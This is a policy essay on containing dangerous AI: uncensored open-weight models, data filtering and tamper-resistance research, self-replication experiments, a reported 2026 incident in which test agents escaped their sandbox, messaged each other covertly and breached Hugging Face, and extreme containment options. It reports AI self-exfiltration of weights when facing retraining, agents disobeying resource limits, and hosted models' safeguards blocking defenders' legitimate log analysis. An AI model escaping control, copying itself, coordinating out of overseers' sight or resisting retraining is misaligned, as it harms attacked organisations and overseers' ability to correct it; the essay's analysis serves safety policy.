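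Attackers already use open models. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attackers who broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. One commentator in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to concentrate on better security. That is probably right about skilled attackers and the models already online, but it is less convincing about people who want a ready-made tool and will give up if they can't find one quickly.

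### Hosting platforms

Hugging Face is the obvious hub for models whose safeguards have been removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July it held more than 6,500 of them, with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". In May, WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, counted over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

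Labels miss many uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) mapped which models and datasets each model was built from, then trained a program to recognise uncensored models from their place in that network. It found more than 11,000. Some had over a million downloads, and one had over 19 million installs. Many downloaders may have wanted fiction or frank medical answers, so these numbers don't measure how many criminals use the models.

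Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its title. The same uploader's other abliterated GLM-5.3 stayed up, though users had to accept conditions to access it. Models that other people advertised for use in attacks also stayed up. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

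An uploader can easily avoid a rule about what a model was designed for by changing the description and leaving the weights alone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, argues that the tool just produces a model that answers questions. Hugging Face could instead test what each model does. If each test took an hour on an eight-chip server, checking all 6,500 models would cost about $156,000 at the same assumed rent. Deciding which results justify removal would be harder, since a company testing its own network's security may want the same help as a criminal trying to break in.

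A ban at a single hub also pushes files towards the next one, so bans work much better if the large sites act together. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. When Transformer gave Hugging Face a list of such models, the company removed some and left others, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

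Large models are harder to move than these small image models, but not by enough to stop a determined person. GLM-5.3 compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up about 160 gigabytes, which would take under four hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Kimi K3 would take about a day and a half. Both could spread through BitTorrent, as LLaMA did.

The security researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everybody a model with the safeguards already removed is a different matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes a similar case for halting downloads, which the institute expects to slow the spread but not reverse it. The institute adds that a developer can publish a safer replacement so that fewer people use the dangerous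 version. This works on people who simply want a good model, but not on those who prefer the old one because it is dangerous.

Governments can put pressure on Hugging Face more easily now that Nvidia has bought it, because Nvidia depends on export licences. But Nvidia also sells the chips people use to run open-weight models, and it has joined an industry campaign against broad limits on those models.

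### Rules for businesses

The House chairmen's report is mostly about companies that don't intend to attack anyone. Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading open-model site, according to Bot Mutiny. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot model, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised the original.

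The chairmen compare this to the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. They consider models harder to trace than radios on a mast, because companies can alter and rename them and build them into other products. But models can be easier to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but that it could move most other uses to a different model almost immediately.

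*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen also want suppliers to list the AI models inside their products, much as food companies list ingredients, and an American programme to build open models that can compete. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill described by MeriTalk, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models without special approval.

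In November the Trump administration was discussing whether to take a milder step and make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. By then, officials had not punished any Chinese developer for distilling American models, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible.

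*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) explains that the Entity List restricts only what American firms supply to a listed company, so it doesn't stop anyone from downloading what that company has published. Zhipu was already on the list for allegedly helping China's military when it released GLM-5.3. Cutting off payments would also have little effect, because Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

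Lawfare reports that the administration was also weighing an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which would apply directly to the hubs. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering its own export limits on Chinese AI, including open weights.

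| Measure | Who would have to comply | Effect on a model already online | Effect on later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on federal and contract use | Agencies and their suppliers | Fewer business users | Less demand, if enough buyers follow |
| Public disclosure | American companies | Some would switch to avoid criticism | Less demand |
| Entity List designation | American suppliers to the developer | None | Training may become slower or costlier |
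| Liability for hosting | Platforms and cloud companies | Harder to find and run | Harder to find and run |
| Chinese export limits | Chinese developers | None | Could stop public release |

None of these measures takes the file away from an attacker who has it. Most aren't meant to, since the chairmen's main concerns are dependence on China and the risk that its models write insecure code. Lower business demand might eventually lead some Chinese developers to stop publishing their best weights, because several now ask large commercial users to negotiate paid licences. That would be a slow and uncertain way to prevent misuse, and it would hurt American firms in the meantime.

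American export rules have a similar gap. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open weights. It dropped the whole rule that May, before companies had to comply. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still help after publication if they target the right chokepoints. Extending them to publication would mean checking every downloader, which Just Security warns would destroy open access and still do little about misuse inside the United States.

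Tech Policy Press argues that open models should not be banned, but also that they should not be exempt from safety reviews, as they are under the government's voluntary framework. A review before release would prevent more misuse than most of the measures in the table.

### Chips and cloud services

Governments might also restrict the computers that run a public model. Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging those buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. New chips would report their location and stop working if they couldn't. Most chips would then stay in a few large data centres, where officials could monitor them if necessary.

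This would be a big change for businesses and universities that own their machines, and it would come too late for the millions of chips people already have. Enforcement has also been weak at a much larger scale. According to Truth on the Market, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had relied on export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. If a well-known company can get that much restricted hardware, a gang that needs only eight chips can probably get them too.

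Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, as banks do. That would deter some people and leave a trail for investigators. The companies would learn less about what a customer is doing, because someone who rents a whole server runs private software on it. To distinguish an attack from ordinary programming, a cloud company would have to inspect the customer's work, which hospitals and law firms would have good reason to refuse. It could more easily watch for unusually large jobs, which still require scarce hardware even when the model is public.

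Services that run an open model for their customers are easier to control, because they see the requests. A law could require services such as Abliteration to block the most dangerous requests or verify who is asking. Sun Media notes that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. Hugging Face lets visitors try models in free online demos, and AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found almost no safeguards on these demos. Better filters there would keep out people who don't own a powerful computer and don't know how to rent one, but a skilled attacker would run the model elsewhere.

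### Building safeguards into the weights

A developer who wants to publish weights can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. Some models got all of the text, and others got a version without documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, and in some versions they then used a classifier to choose which of these to remove. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used in training.

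The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models on general tests but scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, describes filtering as more than ten times as effective.

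An attack of this size needs little computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the attack needs

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

One leading chip could train a filtered model on 300 million tokens of text in about nine hours. Collecting the text is harder, since it amounts to a couple of thousand books. Filtering therefore helps most when the dangerous knowledge is rare and scattered, and less against an attacker who already has a good collection of papers.

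Such an attacker may not need to retrain the model. When the researchers put the relevant information in the prompt, filtered models could still use it. A model with a search tool may therefore recover some of what its developer removed. The experiments also used small models and a single subject, and the results may not hold for a model large enough to infer the missing facts.

Hacking ability looks much harder to remove by filtering training data. A model that can write good software already has most of the skills needed to find flaws in it, and removing all code from the training data would make the model useless to programmers. Zhipu did the opposite with GLM-5.3 by giving it practice at finding flaws. Filtering works only if developers choose to do it, and it can't help with models that are already public.

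Other researchers have tried to make models resist harmful fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) did it by rehearsing attacks during training. At each step they simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model, measured how much dangerous ability came back, and adjusted the original weights to make that recovery harder:

minimise over θ: average over attacks A of L_danger(A(θ)) + c × L_useful(θ).

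Here θ is the weights and A(θ) is the model after attack A. L_danger is high when the attack recovers dangerous ability, L_useful is high when the original model does badly at ordinary work, and c sets the balance between the two. The method's weakness is that the developer has to guess the attacks. Qi and colleagues found later that year that small changes, such as shuffling the attacker's training examples, could defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute says dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods of this kind.

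Since these defences are unreliable, a developer should attack its own model before publishing it. In 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and released the original after judging that the copy stayed below its threshold for high risk. The UK AI Security Institute considers filtering and audits with full access to the weights the two most important tools for open models. Even a good audit covers only the methods known at the time. An audit done before the s1 dataset appeared, for example, would have missed the new way to reason that it gave ordinary models.

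### Could the United States require a licence to publish weights?

A law that made developers wait for permission to publish model weights would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block speech before it is published. No court has decided whether model weights count as speech, and Vagle (2026) treats the question as open in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

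People who think model weights count as speech argue that they should be treated like source code, citing the encryption case that Daniel Bernstein brought in the 1990s. But as Lawfare explains, that court's reasoning depended on people being able to read source code. A programmer can learn an idea from Bernstein's code, but nobody can learn much by reading 320 billion numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about a proposed California law, calls the free-speech objection quite weak, even though its contributors disagreed about whether the law was a good idea.

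Another contributor to Lawfare argues that language models are a form of "pure speech", because they are made from human expression and model it. On that view, a court should apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means of acting on it. This would give a model that designs pathogens the same protection as a pamphlet, so a court would probably look for a way to separate what the model does from what it expresses.

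Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still consider limits on open release a prior restraint. They also think the Constitution protects text that people write using a model as a tool, so someone challenging the limits would have an argument even if the weights were unprotected. Salib (2024) disagrees that such text is protected. Because ChatGPT can produce almost anything, including ideas that neither its developer nor its user has thought of, Salib sees no human speaker whose message a court could protect. Salib still accepts that a law can burden people's speech indirectly, in which case courts would apply a milder test.

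Restricting foreign models raises a further problem, because Americans have some right to receive foreign speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist mail from abroad. But in January 2025 the Court upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. It assumed without deciding that speech rights were at stake, and it accepted the government's concern about Americans' data. Under these rulings, a narrow rule for models with proven abilities to do serious harm would be easier to defend than a ban on all Chinese models.

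Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship, also in 1965. A censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove there that the law allowed the ban. A similar rule for weights might allow a few weeks of testing before release, with a judge deciding any longer delay. Zhipu chose to wait two weeks. An American licensing rule couldn't make the company wait again, but could stop Hugging Face from distributing the weights in the United States until somebody had tested them.

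## Could an AI that copies itself be contained?

An AI agent that could copy itself could spread without a person publishing, leaking or stealing its weights. It would need access to its own weights, a computer powerful enough to run them, and either the money to rent that computer or the skill to break into it. It would also have to persist, which means staying on the machine after a restart or after the owner starts looking for it.

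The British government's AI Security Institute separately tests abilities an AI would need to copy itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on 11 simplified tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two leading models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

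In a real attempt, an AI would have to complete every step in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 percent chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. The institute thought 2025 models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

### From separate skills to working copies

In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported more than 1,000 runs that tested the steps together. The agent had to break into a weakly protected machine, install a language model there and get the new copy to answer questions.

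| Model | Runs it refused | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 19% | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Their scores show that they can set up a working AI on somebody else's machine, but not that they could escape. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and for them the third column matters more than the fourth, because anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

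A copy could also make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after one initial instruction. In separate runs with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third.

Whether such a system would keep spreading depends on its reproduction number, as with a disease. Suppose each copy finds *a* suitable machines a day, copies itself onto a share *p* of them, and runs for *d* days before somebody removes it. Then

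R = a × p × d.

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. If *p* is one third and each copy finds one suitable machine a day, it makes an average of 3.3 new copies in ten days and the population grows. If it finds only one a week, it makes about 0.5 and the population dies out. Defenders could also stop the copies that find a machine every day by removing each one within two days, which would lower R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, to 0.67.

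These search rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Air and colleagues, who gave their agents the address of each target, think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle in practice. Few servers on the open internet have the chips to run a capable model. The test machines also lacked ordinary defences, such as software that detects intruders, so *p* would be lower against a well-run company.

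In October 2026 Anthropic described its own self-replication experiments. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the whole process, while Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Reuters notes that Anthropic had simplified the tests and removed some security steps. Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion parameters, succeeded a third of the time in Air and colleagues' tests, so the results depend heavily on how hard the test is.

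Anthropic also warned that small models might be able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes within months, according to KSL, an American news outlet. These models would have to be much smaller than those in the table. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 13.5 gigabytes, more memory than such devices usually have. Bonifacic considers the threat less new than it seems in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026). The Mozi botnet, for instance, has run on household devices for years without any AI. A model that could look for new security flaws by itself would still be harder to stop than a program with a fixed set of attacks.

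### Would a model try?

An AI that can copy itself may never do so unless someone tells it to. As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no model attempt it spontaneously. Researchers have produced this behaviour by putting models under pressure. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents control of a cluster of machines and measured how often they started extra copies of themselves. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 90 percent of runs. When the agents were told not to use the cluster's resources, o4-mini copied itself in only 20 percent of runs, and the Claude models stopped copying themselves completely.

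A clear instruction made a large difference, which is somewhat reassuring, but one model still disobeyed it in a fifth of runs. In an earlier experiment that Air and colleagues describe, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. The researchers had set up the opportunity, so we can't infer from these rates how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

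A criminal could also order a model to spread, and then the model's own inclinations wouldn't matter. Despite the rising test scores, developers have given self-copying less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic removed it from its list of triggers for stronger safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how far AI agents can get without copying themselves. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it never intended to release. On 8 July, agents running these models escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face to look for material that might help them pass the test.

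The agents were supposed to work alone, but they had found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. When one agent found a password or a new method, hundreds of others could use it.

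Access and techniques spread, even though the models stayed where they were. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. OpenAI's account of the intrusion doesn't list the agents' own weights among the things they moved. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

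Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI that sorts through security alerts. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. These repairs may not have been the only reason the attack ended. METR found that many of the agents' test runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons it couldn't determine, and activity dropped sharply the next day.

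Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to work out what had happened, not to stop the agents. Its staff first tried leading hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours instead of days. GLM-5.2 later copied itself in Anthropic's simplified tests, but a rule that stopped it from spreading would also have kept it from these defenders.

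OpenAI could end the agents' activity because the models ran on its own computers, but it did not connect its models to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, twelve days after the escape. An alert on 27 June had already led staff to suspicious activity in the same series of tests, and they decided not to stop the run. A self-copying system that doubled once a day would have grown from one copy to about 4,000 in twelve days.

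Once OpenAI understood the problem, it stopped the tests, blocked outgoing connections and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models and secured the weights. On 29 July staff found one more version still running, which the company had missed even though it was searching its own computers and had every reason to be thorough.

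### Cutting off the machines

Defenders would first respond to a self-copying system much as they did at Hugging Face and OpenAI, by trying to take away the things it needs.

| What the system needs | Local measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Lock up stored copies and limit outgoing data | A model that anyone can download elsewhere |
| Computing power | Isolate the network, close the cloud account or cut the power | Copies on other companies' machines |
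| Money | Freeze accounts and payments | Hijacked machines, which the system doesn't pay for |
| Persistence | Revoke credentials and rebuild machines | Keys nobody knows about, and copies that aren't running |

Isolating a network stops a copy from reaching new targets while investigators study it. Revoking credentials locks the copy out of every service that accepted the stolen password or key. Closing a cloud account or cutting the power stops the copy immediately, though shutting down a data centre may also disrupt hospitals or banks that use it. These measures work best together, because a copy that keeps one valid password may get back into a machine that somebody has just cleaned.

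OpenAI dealt with a break-in on one of its internal services in early July. Two weeks later, on 19 July, agents running a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the service.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes between containing an AI and removing the threat. Authorities can leave a system running in isolation for a while, but if they reconnect the network before neutralising the system, it is no longer contained. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices.

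Gruetzemacher also proposes different responses to accidents and to hostile systems. An accident, such as many agents competing for resources faster than people can supervise them, calls for an automatic circuit breaker like the one that halts trading on a stock exchange. If a system is actively resisting, people would authorise each step separately, starting with closer monitoring and isolation of particular machines, then shutting down networks and denying computing power, and finally cutting electricity across a region or more.

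An automatic breaker might have stopped the OpenAI tests on 27 June. It would also stop many harmless tests, so companies would have to accept some wasted work. For larger incidents, nobody has settled when an emergency begins. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that developers' safety policies had no clear thresholds for declaring one. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

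### Would the hardware give it away?

Sceptics point out that a large model can't run on just any computer. Kimi K3, for example, needs several of Nvidia's largest chips, and moving its weights would take a while on most connections. These machines are expensive, and their owners usually notice when someone else uses them. Renting them leaves a customer record and a monthly bill. On this view, defenders should be able to find a runaway leading model while it is still on only a few machines.

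This is a strong objection for the largest models, and it supports acting early. A leading model would also have to get its weights out of the developer's data centre, which nobody has shown happening in a real incident. But an agent can install a different model instead of copying its original one. In tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen, and in some runs it downloaded the public weights rather than transferring them from the machine where it started.

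Smaller models are much less conspicuous. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one data-centre chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and Air and colleagues expect it to fit on a high-end home graphics card too. Large file transfers and busy chips could still reveal it, but both are routine at companies that work with AI. In the tests, each copy also set itself up a little differently, so defenders who had found one couldn't simply search for identical setups to find the others.

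The runaway models that are easiest to hide are also less capable. A 27-billion-parameter model would probably make more mistakes than Opus 4.6 and be worse at avoiding capture. This trade-off gets less severe each year as developers fit more ability into small models. Hardware gives defenders an advantage in the first days of an incident with a large model, but they can't count on that advantage against the small models of a few years from now.

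Paying for computing might also expose an AI that copies itself. Running a thousand copies of Qwen3.6-27B on rented chips would cost about $730,000 to $1.5 million a month. The AI would have to earn or steal that much and pass it through accounts that banks and cloud companies could freeze. It could avoid the bill by hijacking machines, but then it would have to find more of them than defenders took back.

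### Three options for a worldwide emergency

If copies of an AI were already running in many countries and threatened a catastrophe, switching off a few data centres wouldn't be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025, RAND PE-A4361-1) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and without other countries' agreement: shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and sending other AI programs after the rogue system. Vermeer considers only extreme cases in which governments might accept enormous damage.

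The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks that exchange routing information about which addresses they can reach, so it can't be shut down from one place. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, no official list of them exists, and automatic systems might undo the change. A capable AI might also build new routes through smaller networks it controlled.

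The domain name system, which translates memorable names into the numerical addresses that computers use, looks easier to shut down, but an AI could bypass it by using the addresses directly. Twelve organisations run the system's root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. If those servers went offline, most lookups would still work for about a day because other computers keep copies of the answers.

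Governments could instead disconnect the exchange points where networks physically meet. There are more than 1,500 of them, and more than 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. Disabling the busiest 10 or 20 exchange points and some of the main cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private connections, links within countries and satellites would carry some of the rest. As in the model of an epidemic reaching Hong Kong, each open route makes closing the others less useful.

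Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies already on machines could keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate. If people reconnected too early, the remaining copies could start spreading again.

Vermeer's second option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics below. A single one would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

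15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

The nuclear explosions would have to be spread out in time because the atmosphere needs to recover between pulses. Their effect on the AI is very uncertain. A windowless metal building can weaken the pulse tenfold, and many data centres have thick walls. The power grid that people depend on is more exposed. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable, and says cutting the power to particular data centres would do less harm if the authorities knew where the AI was.

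The third option is to release AI tools against the rogue system. One kind would copy itself onto the same machines and use up their computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Another would hunt for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, though they don't exist yet. The tools that hunt for copies could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal.

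An AI sent to hunt down an adaptable rogue AI might need much of the independence that made its target dangerous. That independence could leave people with a second AI they can't control, but strict limits could make the hunter too weak to win. A built-in off switch would help people shut it down afterwards, unless the rogue AI found the switch first. Removing a program from other people's machines can also be harder than it sounds, as the attempt to clean up the Mozi botnet showed.

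### What would an internet shutdown cost?

Governments have often shut down the internet within their own borders, so there are some estimates of what a shutdown costs. In January 2011, Egypt's government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect during mass protests. It could do this quickly because a few companies carried nearly all the traffic and had to obey its orders. The OECD estimated the direct cost of the five-day shutdown at about $90 million, mostly in lost telephone and internet business, not counting the harm to tourism, online shops and call centres.

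In 2016 Darrell West of the Brookings Institution estimated that 81 internet shutdowns in 19 countries had cost at least $2.4 billion over a year. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated that same year that a shutdown costs a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. At that rate, a shutdown would cost the United States, with about 340 million people, roughly $800 million a day, and the whole world about $19 billion a day.

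The worldwide figure is very rough. It is too high for countries where few people are online, but the economy depends on the internet far more now than it did in 2016. A national shutdown also leaves systems in other countries running, so Egyptian companies could still telephone a bank or supplier abroad. In a global shutdown, those systems might fail too. Payments, hospitals, traffic control and parts of the water and power supply could suffer, and some of that harm would be deaths rather than lost income.

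By these estimates, a short shutdown would be much cheaper than a catastrophe that killed millions of people, but far too expensive to order on a false alarm. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power. This would reduce the harm of a shutdown and make leaders more willing to order one in time. It would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so the money wouldn't be wasted even if no AI ever escaped.

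### Finding out who is responsible

Before ordering any of this, a government would have to know what it was facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants' advice depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI acting alone or someone else, and the resulting plans were incompatible. For example, a government that blamed China might threaten it, but would need China's help to switch off rogue copies running on Chinese machines.

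The participants therefore wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly, but waiting for certainty would give the agents more time to spread. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might already have spread too far for an effective response. They recommended strengthening important infrastructure and writing a detailed plan before any crisis. Because the attack was invented, these discussions are better evidence of how officials might disagree than of what an AI could do.

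The Hugging Face case suggests that identifying the source would be slow. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The companies made the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and Hugging Face recognised an OpenAI address in its own records. That was a week after the attack ended, even though they were cooperating and neither had to consider the possibility of war.

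Some of the preparation is fairly easy. Governments could agree in advance on who to call and how to communicate if the internet is down. Companies could practise revoking all their credentials at once. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run on their own machines, so they don't discover during an attack that a hosted model won't help them.

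## What does containment cost, and when is it worth it?

AI developers add safeguards to stop attackers, but in July 2026 those safeguards also stopped Hugging Face's staff from using leading models to analyse an attack on the company's servers. A restriction's collateral cost is the harm it does to people it wasn't meant to stop. This harm falls on four groups.

| Who bears the cost | What they lose | Example |
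|---|---|---|
| Defenders and safety researchers | Tools for finding flaws, analysing attacks and studying models | Approved partners went without Mythos 5 for two weeks or more in June 2026 |
| Scientists and inventors | Methods and results they could have built on | University researchers can't check training methods that companies keep secret |
| Smaller firms and countries | A choice of suppliers, and control over when access ends | Legion LegalTech's products depended on a model that went offline in an evening |
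| The public | Competition, and a say in how powerful AI is used | The White House finished its testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it |

Some of these losses are easy to miss because, while a company will complain if its product stops working, nobody records the projects that researchers never start.

Safety researchers depend on open weights more than most users do. Andrew Arditi's team, for example, could find what controls a model's refusals only because it could read and change the internal numbers of 13 open models. Customers of a hosted model usually can't do this. The team's discovery helped explain why safety training is fragile.

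### Security rules and germ research

Other fields have better measurements of how restrictions affect research. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed two laws that controlled who could handle certain dangerous germs and how laboratories had to guard them. A study led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, published in 2010 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using a common bacterium that the laws didn't cover as a control.

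Scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterwards, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The cost of a paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to $333,000. Discover Magazine's *Study* reports that Ebola papers fell from 14 to six per $1 million, while the control's figure stayed the same. It attributes much of the problem to record-keeping.

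The laws probably don't explain the whole drop. The total number of papers rose because the government was spending far more on defence against biological attacks, and a field that suddenly gets a lot of money has to build laboratories and train newcomers before it publishes much. The control bacterium didn't attract such spending, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of rapid growth. The team also found that research had not become concentrated in a few approved institutions, which some people had feared would happen.

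Papers per dollar don't measure whether the rules prevented an attack, but they show how a security measure can reduce security, because some of the lost research would have gone into vaccines and treatments. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning by Casadevall and Relman that the rules might therefore leave society more vulnerable to biological weapons.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies a broader restriction, the secrecy orders that the United States Patent Office issued during the Second World War. From July 1940, the office could order inventors to keep their applications secret for as long as officials thought necessary. Inventors couldn't appeal, and from 1941 they risked two years in prison if they disclosed a secret invention. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one application in 25. In the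 peak years, it sealed more than half of the applications in radar and cryptography. It lifted nearly all the orders on a single day, 30 November 1945, which makes their effects easier to measure.

Gross first compared the change in firms' patenting after the war with the share of their wartime applications that officials had sealed. For every ten percentage points of a firm's applications sealed in a field, its chance of patenting anything in that field in the late 1940s fell by about 2.7 points. The drop was 6.7 points for firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, and Gross found no statistically clear effect for larger firms. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross thinks many did less research, because large firms reacted least even though they would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

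To measure the effect on other inventors, Gross compared applications from 1940, which could stay secret for five years, with those from mid-1945, which stayed secret for only a few months. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for each patent's age and field. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years later. Inventors eventually returned to these ideas, but a few years of follow-on work never happened.

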